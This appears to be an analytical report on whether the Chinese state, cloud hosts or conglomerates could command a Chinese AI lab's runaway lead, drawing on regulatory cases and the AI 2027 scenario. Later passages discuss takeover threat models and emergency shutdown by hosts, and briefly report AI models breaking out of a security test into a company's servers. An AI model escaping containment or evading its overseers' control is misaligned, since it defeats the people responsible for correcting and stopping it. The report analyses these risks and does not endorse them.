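If the state can give Moonshot the same order as Alibaba, the best reason to go through Alibaba is secrecy. An agency that demanded the weights from Moonshot would alert the founders, who might hide their next results, delete files or try to leave the country. If it went to Alibaba instead, Alibaba would have to keep quiet about any intelligence work it learned of, and anyone who leaked a related state secret could be detained. Alibaba's standard contract allows disclosure when the authorities legally require it, so Moonshot might never find out.

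Encryption could block this plan. China's Counterterrorism Law requires telecom and internet companies to help the authorities with decryption in terrorism cases, but Alibaba can't decrypt files without the key. If only Moonshot held the key, officials would have to approach Moonshot and would lose the secrecy of going through Alibaba. The legal route through the host is therefore most useful against labs that let the host hold their keys.

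A host could also act faster than a lab whose founders objected. Moonshot's lawyers could ask for the order in writing, and its engineers could claim technical problems for weeks, while Alibaba's technicians could suspend Moonshot's account in minutes. But Alibaba would have to agree first, and its managers might also stall to protect Alibaba's other customers and its stake in Moonshot. China Telecom's managers would have less reason to resist and more to lose by resisting, since the Party controls their appointments. The same statutes bind private and state-linked hosts, so the difference between them has more to do with who appoints their managers.

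Physical control would matter most if the lab refused to cooperate at all. If officials held Alibaba's machines and a readable copy of the model, they could keep using the model even if the founders withheld passwords and the researchers stopped work. Arresting the founders would not give officials that ability if the weights and chips were in Malaysia, where they have no legal power over the data centre's owner.

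## How the state and the conglomerates have used their leverage so far

Chinese law would let officials demand a great deal from a host or a lab, but the public cases since 2020 give a better idea of what they choose to do with that power. In most of these cases, officials dealt directly with a company or its founders. Officials have used hosts mainly to decide which chips go into Chinese data centres. Alibaba, the best-known investor-host, kept supplying Moonshot even when Moonshot was beating it.

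### Ant, Alibaba and Didi

On 2 November 2020, four Chinese financial regulators summoned Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and two executives of its payments affiliate Ant, which Ma controlled. Nine days earlier, Ma had criticised financial regulation in a public speech. On 3 November, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's listing, two days before trading was due to start, and Ant halted its parallel listing in Hong Kong. Ant had expected to raise at least $34 billion from the two listings. The exchange cited the summons and changes in regulation as reasons why Ant might no longer qualify to list.

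In December 2020 the market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Alibaba. In April 2021 it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, for stopping merchants from selling on rival sites. Alibaba accepted the fine and promised to change its practices. Ant agreed to restructure under the central bank's supervision, and in January 2023 Jack Ma gave up control of it, cutting his share of the votes from more than 50% to about 6%.

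Regulators stopped Ant's listing in one day but took more than two years to change who controlled the company. In a takeoff, they might be able to block a lab's fundraising or product launch in time to matter, but a restructuring that took as long as Ant's would probably come too late. None of these measures involved Ant's servers, so a lab that owned all its chips would have been just as exposed to them.

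A smaller case began in November 2021, when an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that much of the internet relies on, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry heard about the flaw some two weeks later. It suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months for not reporting the flaw sooner, Reuters reported, citing Chinese media. The penalty was light, but it might make a cloud host quicker to tell officials if it notices a tenant's extraordinary new model.

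The internet regulator used intermediaries against the ride-hailing company Didi in July 2021. Two days after Didi listed in New York, the regulator opened a cybersecurity review. It soon publicly ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and they complied. Existing customers could still book rides, but Didi could not easily win new ones. A year later, after Didi had left the New York exchange, the regulator fined it 8 billion yuan. An app store controls a company's access to customers much as a cloud provider controls a lab's access to chips, so officials could presumably use a cloud provider the same way.

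### Which chips the hosts may buy

Since 2025 the government has repeatedly told China's largest technology companies whether to buy Nvidia chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Officials had already discouraged purchases of the H20 and summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in that chip.

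State-funded data centres face a stricter rule. *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (Reuters, via Free Malaysia Today, November 2025) describes guidance requiring new projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. A lab that rents from a new state-funded centre will therefore get Ascend or another Chinese chip.

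Chinese officials changed their instructions on Nvidia's H200 chip within weeks. On 13 January 2026 they summoned technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary, and customs officials told import agents that it could not enter the country, according to MEXC's *China’s customs agents told Nvidia’s H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* (2026). By 28 January the government had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, while other companies waited in a queue, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). That is 20 times the number of Nvidia chips Moonshot reportedly rents from Alibaba.

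State-linked clouds may not have been eligible for Nvidia's H200 chips. The Decoder (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in January that Beijing planned, for security reasons, to bar state-owned enterprises, government agencies and critical infrastructure from using them. If officials applied the ban to China Telecom's cloud, a lab that wanted new, legally imported Nvidia chips would have had to rent them from a private host, which would have made the state's own clouds less attractive to the labs it might want to watch.

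The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* says that the US had cleared about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 H200s each, but no chips had shipped. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Beijing was blocking them.

In September 2026 the industry ministry asked companies including ByteDance and Alibaba how many of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation chips they planned to buy. It told some that it intended to approve the purchases, according to ChinaTechNews' *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). A month later, Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) put the three conglomerates' orders at more than three million cards. One source said Nvidia had warned that buyers might get only 5 to 10% of what they asked for, which would be roughly 150,000 to 300,000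 cards for the three.

The size of those orders suggests that the conglomerates had held back because officials told them to, not because they preferred Chinese chips. Their restraint is good evidence that big hosts follow instructions they dislike, at least when officials can check imports at the border. The instructions also affect labs that never receive them, since a lab can rent only the chips its host has.

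These measures all fit an industrial policy of building up Chinese chipmakers and reducing reliance on the US. There is no sign that officials designed any of them to punish or control a particular lab. But the ministry now asks the largest hosts for their purchase plans and decides whether to approve them, so in a takeoff it could direct chips to a favoured lab's host without a new law or a public order.

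### Pressure on DeepSeek

DeepSeek owns much of its computing, which makes it a useful comparison with the labs that rent. After its R1 model succeeded in January 2025, officials encouraged it to switch to Ascend chips. It returned to Nvidia for training after a run on Ascend failed, as the Financial Times reported that August. In July 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still spoke of a reliance on Nvidia chips for AI development, according to Chinese media reports cited by Fortune (2026).

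Officials made a specific request of DeepSeek, which met only part of it, and there is no public record that they punished the company. Ten months after the Financial Times story, a state fund was among its investors. The officials may have accepted that Ascend wasn't ready. If so, this case is weak evidence of how they would respond to a lab that could do what they wanted but refused.

The pressure on DeepSeek's staff has been firmer. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports, and that officials in its home province were screening investors who wanted to meet its leaders. That month Beijing also reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the US, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026 government agencies were requiring people in advanced AI work whom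 they considered strategically important to get approval before going abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The companies affected include Alibaba and DeepSeek.

These limits keep researchers' unwritten knowledge in China, which having a copy of a model's weights would not do. They apply equally to a conglomerate with its own cloud and a lab with its own clusters, so the state didn't need a host's help to impose them. They don't determine what researchers work on, but a researcher who needs an agency's permission to attend a conference has one more reason to stay on good terms with that agency.

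### The review of Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus, a start-up founded by a Chinese team, makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. It moved its headquarters to Singapore and closed its operations in China. Meta bought it in late December 2025 for around $2 billion, and on 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine the deal, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

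In March regulators called Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report relayed by Quartz (2026). Meta said that its acquisition of Manus was lawful and that it expected a good outcome. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, issued a one-sentence statement banning foreign investment in Manus and telling the parties to withdraw from the acquisition (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*).

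The NDRC used China's 2021 rules on security reviews of foreign investment. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, calls this probably the first publicly reported ban under those rules on a foreign takeover of a Chinese AI company. The rules cover purchases that give a foreigner control of a company in a sensitive field, where control includes material influence over its technology or staff. A review can take 105 working days or longer, and reviewers can order the parties to sell shares or restore the company to its earlier position. According to Zhou, reviewers look at where a company's technology, people and data come from, so a head office in Singapore gives little protection.

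Meta and Manus complied. By June, Manus's early investors, including Tencent, were planning to buy the company back for about $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In September, TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that Manus was independent again under its original founders.

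Manus isn't a frontier lab, since it builds its products on other companies' models, but this is the best documented case of the Chinese state forcing an AI company to reverse a major decision. The order came less than four months after the first announcement, and Manus resumed independent operations roughly four months later. Officials acted on the founders and the deal, and no cloud provider is known to have played a part.

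Holding the Manus founders in China did not stop the work. Former Manus employees kept working at Meta's office in Singapore, according to Quartz. If Manus had been running a secret model on machines in China, officials could have shut it down within hours, even with staff in Singapore.

### Money from abroad and from the state

Also in April 2026, regulators restricted American investment in the labs. Sultan and Lamba, in a Reuters story that relays a Bloomberg report, write that the NDRC and other regulators had told several private technology companies, including Moonshot and StepFun, to reject American capital in funding rounds unless they had explicit approval. Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) presents the guidance as part of Beijing's response to the Manus sale.

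There is no report that Moonshot objected, and its valuation reached $20 billion the next month. But a lab that turns away American investors has to raise more from Chinese ones, including Alibaba, Tencent and state funds. The guidance may therefore give the conglomerates more influence over the labs even if officials only wanted to keep Americans out.

Over the following weeks the commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and others about limiting foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones. Officials also raised possible new restrictions on who may fund AI start-ups, according to one person familiar with the talks cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Alibaba attended as a model developer, and nothing indicates that officials asked it to do anything about the labs it hosts.

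DeepSeek and MiniMax registered under the same ministry's October export rules within six days, according to the state-media post quoted in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Either the process is easy or officials wanted two quick successes to reassure everyone else. Officials could now run the procedure more slowly for a lab they wanted to pressure.

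In June 2026 the state also bought into DeepSeek. Most investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round had to invest through a partnership managed by Liang, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling. According to The Decoder, only the state-backed AI investment fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) reports that the fund invested 1 billion yuan and Tencent 10 billion.

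At the round's valuation of about $50 billion, the fund owns about 0.3% of the company. If its shares carry ordinary votes, it can't block anything. It may have negotiated special rights, though none are public, and even a tiny shareholder can ask for information. Tencent, a potential host, invested ten times as much without getting a vote. A lab with its own chips and plenty of willing investors could evidently set the terms.

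### 01.AI hands its large-model training to Alibaba

01.AI had a much weaker position. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, founded it in 2023, and Alibaba's cloud division invested that year. In January 2025 the two companies announced a joint laboratory for industrial AI models. Lee told the Chinese outlet LatePost that most of 01.AI's training and infrastructure engineers would join the laboratory and become Alibaba employees. 01.AI would stop training the largest models, which Lee said only big companies could afford, and focus on smaller models and on applications. Lee denied rumours that Alibaba had acquired the company.

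Alibaba hired the people who knew how to train 01.AI's models, which is the closest recorded case to a conglomerate taking over a lab's frontier work. It gained more by hiring them than it could have by copying files, and as their employer it could decide what they worked on.

There is no evidence that Alibaba obtained this by threatening to withhold computing. 01.AI had less and less reason to compete, since it couldn't match its rivals' spending and DeepSeek was about to release a better model for free. Two months later, 01.AI was selling businesses a service built on DeepSeek's models. An investor-host can absorb a lab that can no longer pay for its own training, but a lab with a large lead would have plenty of other willing investors.

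### Moonshot overtakes its host

Moonshot is the better test of how a company that both invests in a lab and hosts it treats that lab when it becomes a successful rival. Moonshot's Kimi K3, unveiled in July 2026, beat Alibaba's Qwen on key measures. Rooprai reported that it did so even though the two teams had access to similar training resources, and that some Alibaba employees were disappointed. Alibaba reportedly rented Moonshot about 20,000 Nvidia chips, when it could have held its rival back by supplying fewer or worse ones and keeping the rest for Qwen. Its cloud also supported K3 as soon as Moonshot released the weights.

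The Next Web notes that Alibaba expects companies it backs to use its cloud. Moonshot, one of those companies, still looked for Blackwell chips elsewhere, and there is no report that Alibaba retaliated.

Alibaba had good commercial reasons for restraint. Suppose it still owned 20% of Moonshot (an invented figure). If Moonshot's value rose from $20 billion to $30 billion, Alibaba's stake would gain $2 billion, nearly six times the rent on 20,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour each. Alibaba also sells computing to anyone who wants to run Kimi, so its cloud division can profit even if Kimi outperforms Alibaba's own models.

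The case is evidence that a cloud company won't routinely hold back a competing lab that it hosts and has invested in. It is weaker evidence about what Alibaba would do if Moonshot kept a model secret, because Alibaba could use K3 like everyone else once the weights were released, and K3 had not displaced Qwen. A secret model that threatened to make Qwen worthless would give Alibaba more reason to interfere, although it would also make Alibaba's shares in Moonshot more valuable.

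### Cut-offs, rationing and prices

There is no well-documented public case of a Chinese host suspending an independent frontier lab, rationing its chips to influence it, or singling it out for higher prices. Alibaba, by contrast, agreed to a much higher purchase cap with MiniMax and doesn't appear to have overcharged it.

The general shortage of chips could hide rationing, though. If Alibaba gave Qwen the next 5,000 chips and told Moonshot to wait until spring, neither company would have to announce it, and even Moonshot might not know the real reason.

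### The cases sorted by denial, access and direction

Few of the cases fit these powers exactly, since most concern ownership, listings or staff instead of computing. The table gives the nearest match.

| Case | What the company did | Route | Nearest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant and Alibaba, 2020–23 | Halted the listing, paid fines, restructured | Direct | Direction, over ownership and business |
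| Didi, 2021–22 | Left the New York exchange, paid a fine | Direct, and through app stores | Denial of new customers |
| Orders on Nvidia purchases, 2025–26 | Held back, then ordered heavily once officials signalled approval | Through hosts, as buyers | Denial of chips |
| State-funded data centres, 2025 | Had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders | Through hosts | Denial of foreign chips |
| DeepSeek and Ascend, 2025 | Complied in part | Direct | Direction, over technology |
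| Travel limits, 2025–26 | No known resistance | Direct, on staff | Direction, over people |
| Manus, 2026 | Reversed the sale to Meta | Direct, on founders and buyer | Direction, over ownership |
| US capital, 2026 | No known resistance | Direct | Direction, over funding |
| Export registration, 2026 | DeepSeek and MiniMax registered | Direct | Direction, over distribution |
| 01.AI and Alibaba, 2025 | Moved most of its training staff to Alibaba | Investor-host | Direction, by hiring the staff |
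| Moonshot and Alibaba, 2026 | Kept renting and overtook Qwen | Investor-host | None used |

Nearly all of the state's known demands have been bans, such as on selling to Meta, accepting American money or buying a certain chip. Officials can enforce a ban without understanding the technology. The main exception is the request that DeepSeek train on Ascend chips, which required its engineers to make something work and produced the weakest result. This one case doesn't prove that such requests work less well than bans, particularly since the chips were a large part of the problem. Still, there is no public example of officials choosing an independent lab's research programme and making the lab carry it out.

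The US government has also used the direct route, through an order about a lab's own service. In June 2026 it ordered that foreigners have no access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to The Straits Times.

### How much the missing cases prove

The table has no case of access, because nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese official or conglomerate used a host to copy a lab's unpublished model. This is weak evidence that no such copying has happened, since a host can copy stored files without interrupting the lab's work, and Chinese law requires companies to keep intelligence work secret.

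The absence of cut-offs is more informative. If a cloud provider suspended Moonshot for a week, customers around the world would notice. MiniMax and Zhipu are listed companies and would probably have to tell investors. Suppose someone began by thinking there was a 50% chance that a host had cut off a major lab, and a 90% chance that the news would have got out if it had. After hearing nothing, they should lower their estimate to about 9%. If they began with the same 50% for secret copying but gave it only a 5% chance of becoming public, hearing nothing should lower their estimate only to about 49%. (The percentages are invented to show the difference.)

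A threat that works may also leave no trace. If an Alibaba manager hinted that Moonshot could get chips more easily by dropping a product, and Moonshot dropped it, outsiders would see an ordinary business decision. Many of the known cases rest on accounts from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters or Bloomberg, and these people are more likely to know about a meeting with several companies than about a private conversation between two.

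The people who could have taken a model have also had little to gain from doing so so far, because labs have published their best work quickly. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3's weights in the same month it unveiled the model.

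## Arguments and scenarios about who would command a Chinese lead

The past cases show how officials and conglomerates treat ordinary companies that displease them. Predicting how they would respond to a runaway lead takes further argument, and there are four main views. The state might act through the host. A conglomerate might use its computing power and its shares in the lab to take control of the lead. The state might give the lab orders directly, so the host would hardly matter. Or so many hosts, provinces and agencies might want the lead that nobody could take command of it quickly. Few analysts hold any of these views in a pure form, and most write about China's AI industry as a whole and say little about hosts and their tenants.

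### The host as the state's instrument

*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the US intelligence company Strider and the US think tank SCSP, comes closest to this view. It calls China's build-out of data centres part of a "state-directed campaign" to dominate AI, led by the Party and with close ties between civilian and military work. If the state directs the construction of data centres, it may seem to follow that it could also direct what happens inside them.

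The argument that the state could control a lab through its cloud host depends on three claims: the state can command the host, the host can make the lab obey, and this route is better than going to the lab directly. The evidence for the first claim is good, since the largest clouds held back from buying Nvidia chips when officials told them to. The second claim is weaker, because a host's main threat is to withdraw its chips, and the damage depends on how many of the lab's chips it supplies.

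Suppose a training run takes 90 days and its speed is proportional to the number of chips. If a host that supplies a share *s* of the chips withdraws at the start, the run takes 90 ÷ (1 − *s*) days. If it withdraws halfway through, only the second half slows down.

| Share of chips withdrawn | Length of the run if the host leaves on day 0 | Length if it leaves on day 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 129 days | 109 days |
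| 60% | 225 days | 158 days |
| 90% | 900 days | 495 days |

The delay grows faster than the share. A host with 30% of the chips can delay the run by 39 days, while one with 60% can delay it by 135. (These are shares of chips, unlike MiniMax's 30%, which compares its Alibaba bill with its research spending.)

The example leaves out several things that would change the result. If engineers needed three weeks to move data and retune the software for the remaining machines, the 129 days would become 150. A failed attempt that would have wasted 20 days on the full cluster would waste 29 days on 70% of it. But if the lab could move chips equal to 20% of the original cluster from serving customers to training, the run would take 100 days.

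The biggest simplification is the assumption that the lab can lose some of its chips and carry on with the others. A large training run normally uses one tightly connected cluster, which usually belongs to one host. If that host withdraws, the run stops until the lab finds another cluster. If another host supplied 30% of the lab's computing but none of the training cluster, its departure would hurt the lab's customers more than its research.

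Delay matters more in a fast takeoff because rivals make more progress while the lab waits. In a 39-day delay, a rival whose own models have made its research ten times faster would make more than a year of progress at the old pace. The delayed lab would keep doing some research with the models it already had, so it wouldn't fall behind by the full amount.

This makes the threat more frightening to the lab, but it also means the state would lose more by carrying it out, especially if the closest rival is American. Officials could threaten more credibly if a second Chinese lab were close behind, or if they would rather have no such model than one they don't control.

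### A conglomerate that wants the lead for itself

No prominent China analyst advocates the second view, but if Moonshot built a model that could do most AI research, Alibaba would clearly have a commercial incentive to use it for Qwen. To take the lead, Alibaba would have to notice the model early, obtain a working copy or hire the people who made it, run it on its own chips, and keep the government from taking it in turn.

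Alibaba might well manage the first three as a host, if it could get a readable copy of the weights. Owning shares would help it much less, since its shares in MiniMax carry few votes. Hiring the staff, as it did at 01.AI, would be harder, because researchers with a decisive lead would have little reason to leave.

The fourth step is the hardest. Alibaba might defy the state in secret for a few weeks, but it couldn't easily do so openly. It depends on official approvals and licences, and its executives have seen what happened to Jack Ma. Such a project would also involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might tell an official about it.

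An extremely capable model could change this balance. *AI 2027*, a fast-takeoff scenario by the American forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists among its lessons that whoever fully controls superintelligent AI could seize total power. A conglomerate with such a system might use it to outwit its regulators. But it would first have to get through a period when the model was valuable enough to attract attention but too weak to protect its owner, and when police could still enter the buildings housing the machines.

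A conglomerate in Alibaba's position would probably do better to go to the government first, report what its tenant had built, and offer to run it. Alibaba could then use the state's authority to get the control that its shares and contracts don't give it, and the state would get an operator with chips and experienced engineers. This seems a more realistic danger for Moonshot than a secret seizure, although it would make Alibaba the state's contractor rather than an independent power.

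American labs also rent computing power from their investors, as Anthropic does from Amazon and Google, but they are better protected from the state. A federal judge blocked the Pentagon's attempt to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to *AI 2027 Update* (2026) by the forecasting company FutureSearch. *China's AI Policies*, a comparative survey, describes large American companies and their government as interdependent, whereas the Chinese state directs much of the investment itself.

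### Direct command in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is also the most detailed account of the state itself taking charge. In the scenario, a fictional Chinese lab called DeepCent stands for companies such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. By mid-2026 it is about six months behind the best American lab. China has around 12% of the world's AI computing power, equivalent to 3 million H100 chips, and a chip shortage holds DeepCent back. China's leader has long distrusted software companies, but now decides to nationalise AI research.

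The scenario then proceeds in stages:

1. In mid-2026 the companies begin to share ideas while they finish their current work. The state creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends it more than 80% of new AI chips. Nearly half of the country's AI computing now works for a group led by DeepCent.
2. By the end of 2026 the companies are sharing model weights and dividing tasks among their data centres. The site's share of new chips passes 90%.
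3. In February 2027 the site has 40% of China's AI computing, equal to 2 million H100s. Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American model, and DeepCent uses it to speed up its own research.
4. By about the middle of 2027, all the best researchers have joined the group.

Two million H100s would be about a hundred times Moonshot's reported cluster at Alibaba. According to the scenario's website, the site would have 10% of the world's AI computing, but 40% of a 12% share is only about 5%.

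The state gathers this computing mostly by redirecting new chips rather than confiscating old ones. If a country's stock of chips doubles and 80% of the additions go to one site, that site ends up with 40% of the total. The existing clouds keep most of their machines, which are busy with things like social media recommendations or scattered among small clusters. The state therefore becomes the lab's host by controlling deliveries, without needing to seize Alibaba Cloud.

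In AI 2027, China centralises because it is behind, and this motive is the weakest part of the scenario as a guide to a Chinese lead. A government whose lab was far ahead would have less reason to merge it with weaker rivals, since moving the researchers and combining the teams would interrupt their work. In the American half of the scenario, industry advisers warn that nationalising the leading lab would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and officials in Beijing could make the same argument.

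Command also requires cooperation. The state could put guards in Moonshot's office on the first day, but officials would still have to rely on the lab's own researchers, or on rivals from Alibaba or DeepSeek, to judge whether the work was going as fast as it could. Direct command would be strongest if the founders were willing, or if the model already did most of the research by itself.

### What has happened to the scenario's predictions for China

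Some of the scenario's starting conditions look accurate. Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the American ones. If China's official computing total for September 2026 counts 16-bit arithmetic, it is equivalent to about 2.6 million H100s, close to the scenario's 3 million.

The political events haven't happened, at least in public. There is no known AI development zone at Tianwan and no known merger of labs. In *从技术变革到全球治理*, a Chinese essay from September, Zhou Li (2026) describes Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu each publishing the full weights of its own flagship model. Labs that had pooled their best work under state direction would be unlikely to keep doing so. Recent chip orders also went to many companies.

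As early as April 2026, FutureSearch found unnerving parallels with the American part of the scenario but called China's part "noticeably absent", which it took as evidence against a major role for China. But companies could easily share ideas unnoticed, whereas a site that received most of the country's new chips would be much harder to hide.

The scenario may simply be early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a step due 15 months after publication would come after about 23 months, in March 2027, if politics keeps pace with technology, which it may not. The same review moved the takeoff from 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, and the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made its forecasts slightly earlier. Nationalisation may still come, but so far the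 state has bought about 0.3% of DeepSeek and left its founder in charge.

### Whether Beijing is centralising computing

Analysts disagree about how far the state is already moving in the direction AI 2027 describes. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that the Party's increasingly centralised technology planners treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a top priority. AGI means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. He traces the effort to a 2018 Politburo session led by Xi Jinping and to state-backed institutes that followed from 2020. If the effort succeeds, he expects it to tie AGI models to the Party's system of government.

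Kyle Chan of Brookings takes nearly the opposite view of the goal, telling a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a tool and are not trying to achieve AGI (Chan 2026). If he is right, they have less reason to gather the country's chips for one large training run, and may prefer to spread them among factories, hospitals and government offices.

RAND's *China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI* credits most of the industry's growth to private companies, with help from the state. It also finds that China allocates AI chips to companies inefficiently. These findings suggest that no single authority sends each chip to the lab that can use it best, although central planners can waste chips too.

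Part of the disagreement arises because people use "centralising" for different activities. The state can plan where data centres go without deciding who uses them. *China's AI takes off* (2026), from the East Asian Institute in Singapore, includes a national computing network and very large data centres among China's main AI infrastructure. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, a Stanford forum on the plan for 2026 to 2030, one contributor argues that the state can do little more to speed up chip development but can make a real difference by coordinating the computing China already has.

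Such coordination would probably connect many sites, rather than the single site in AI 2027. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post from a data centre contractor, describes a network switched on in December 2025 that links 40 cities and supposedly reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That figure deserves caution because light needs about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre, around 10,000 times the extra delay between servers in Huawei's CloudMatrix. Engineers can design a run so that distant sites exchange results less often, but this is harder than using one cluster.

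A network like this could still affect who commands a lab. Today, Moonshot might be able to leave Alibaba for Tencent. If one state body assigned work across most large data centres, a lab would deal with the same authority wherever it went, and who owned each data centre would matter less. There is no sign that the network now has this role in frontier training.

Singer and Sheehan (2025) offer a way to reconcile some of these views in the Carnegie paper *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*. They find that since 2017 Chinese policy has cycled between promoting growth and imposing control, depending on how strong the leadership thinks China's technology and economy are. Current policy is therefore a poor guide to what would happen after a breakthrough. A lead would give officials more confidence in the technology and more reason to worry about who had it, which could lead them to impose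 control quite suddenly.

### The Qiushi essay and official fears of a takeoff

The state can't command a takeoff lead quickly unless officials recognise one. A November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, suggests that the idea of a takeoff has reached the Party's theorists. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

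jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a review of Chinese reactions on the forum LessWrong, cites Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The review also gives reasons for caution. Readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

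The warning is one sentence in a long essay about international rules. It ends a list of dangers that includes faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water systems and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan writes much more about poor countries' lack of computing and about American export controls. Qing Yuan proposes monitoring, early warnings, emergency plans and firm limits that keep AI under human control, but does not call for a pause.

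However, the journal's website repeated the sentence eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*, a shorter version of the essay, so it was not a slip. In July, after OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into the servers of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, the same site had published a commentary on loss of control, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？*. It presented the incident as an example of what lax American regulation leads to. The November essay does not distinguish between American and Chinese models in this way.

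Other officials have a more political fear. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party rule* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the head of China's main intelligence agency, warned that AI could pose an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) adds that policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that worry American researchers. An agency that sees AI as a threat to the regime is unlikely to let Moonshot's founders or Alibaba's shareholders control a runaway lead.

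There are also signs of less concern. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, notes that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as fearmongering, and that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has questioned whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to pose such risks. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", but his impression is that Chinese companies expect AI to match people and don't expect it to go far beyond them. If officials think the same way, they might treat the start of a takeoff as another good model release. A host that understood its tenant's work better than the ministries did would then have some time to act alone.

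### What a host would add to the state's own powers

Officials who fear losing control of an AI model have a reason to care about hosts even if the lab obeys them. If a model began to act against its makers' wishes, the founders might want to stop it but be unable to. The company running the data centre could cut the power or the network. This would work only if no copies were running elsewhere, so officials would need to know every host the lab used and reach them all at about the same time.

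Less dramatically, a host could offer more chips instead of threatening to take them away. On the assumptions of the 90-day example, doubling the chips would shorten the run to 45 days. A lab that feared a close rival might accept inspectors, a state shareholder or a list of priority projects in exchange. DeepCent is in a similar position in AI 2027, where it can't make full use of its talent without government support.

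An offer of this kind suits the state better than withdrawal because it strengthens the lead while giving officials some say over it. Private hosts can make the same offer, but only with the chips they have. The state can approve imports, influence Huawei's deliveries and ask several clouds to free up capacity at once. Its advantage would be greatest while chips were scarce, since a lab with plenty of its own could refuse the offer.

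Controlling the chips or the power switch would not give the state the researchers' judgement, and in most situations officials could reach the founders without going through the host. So the view that the host hardly matters is mostly right about ordinary orders. It is less convincing for a sudden expansion or an emergency shutdown, when someone with access to the machines has to act within hours or days.

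### Too many rivals for quick command

The last view starts from the number of organisations that would want a say. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a local pursuit of AGI in which Huawei, a city development zone and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences have been working together on AI that learns by interacting with its surroundings. They are testing the approach in Wuhan and plan to extend it nationwide. Such a group would have its own reasons to want a breakthrough model, and its own allies in Beijing. The case also shows that central, local and private organisations can cooperate when they want the same thing.

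Chinese agencies and companies might want different things from a model with a decisive lead. State security would probably want secrecy, the economic planners might want it used in factories, the commerce ministry would want to control exports, and Alibaba would want to sell it. In *China's Mythos Moment*, ChinaTalk imagines Zhipu making a breakthrough with a fictional GLM 6 and sketches several outcomes it considers plausible, from an ordinary public release to a model that stays inside labs and ministries. If Zhipu released the weights before officials had agreed on what to do, no one would have an exclusive lead to command.

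This rivalry would leave nobody in command only if it outlasted the takeoff and nobody senior settled it first. China's political system is built for top leaders to settle such disputes once the disputes reach them. In January 2026, officials reversed their instructions on Nvidia's H200 in 15 days. The Manus case took months, but the founders could not leave the country during that time.

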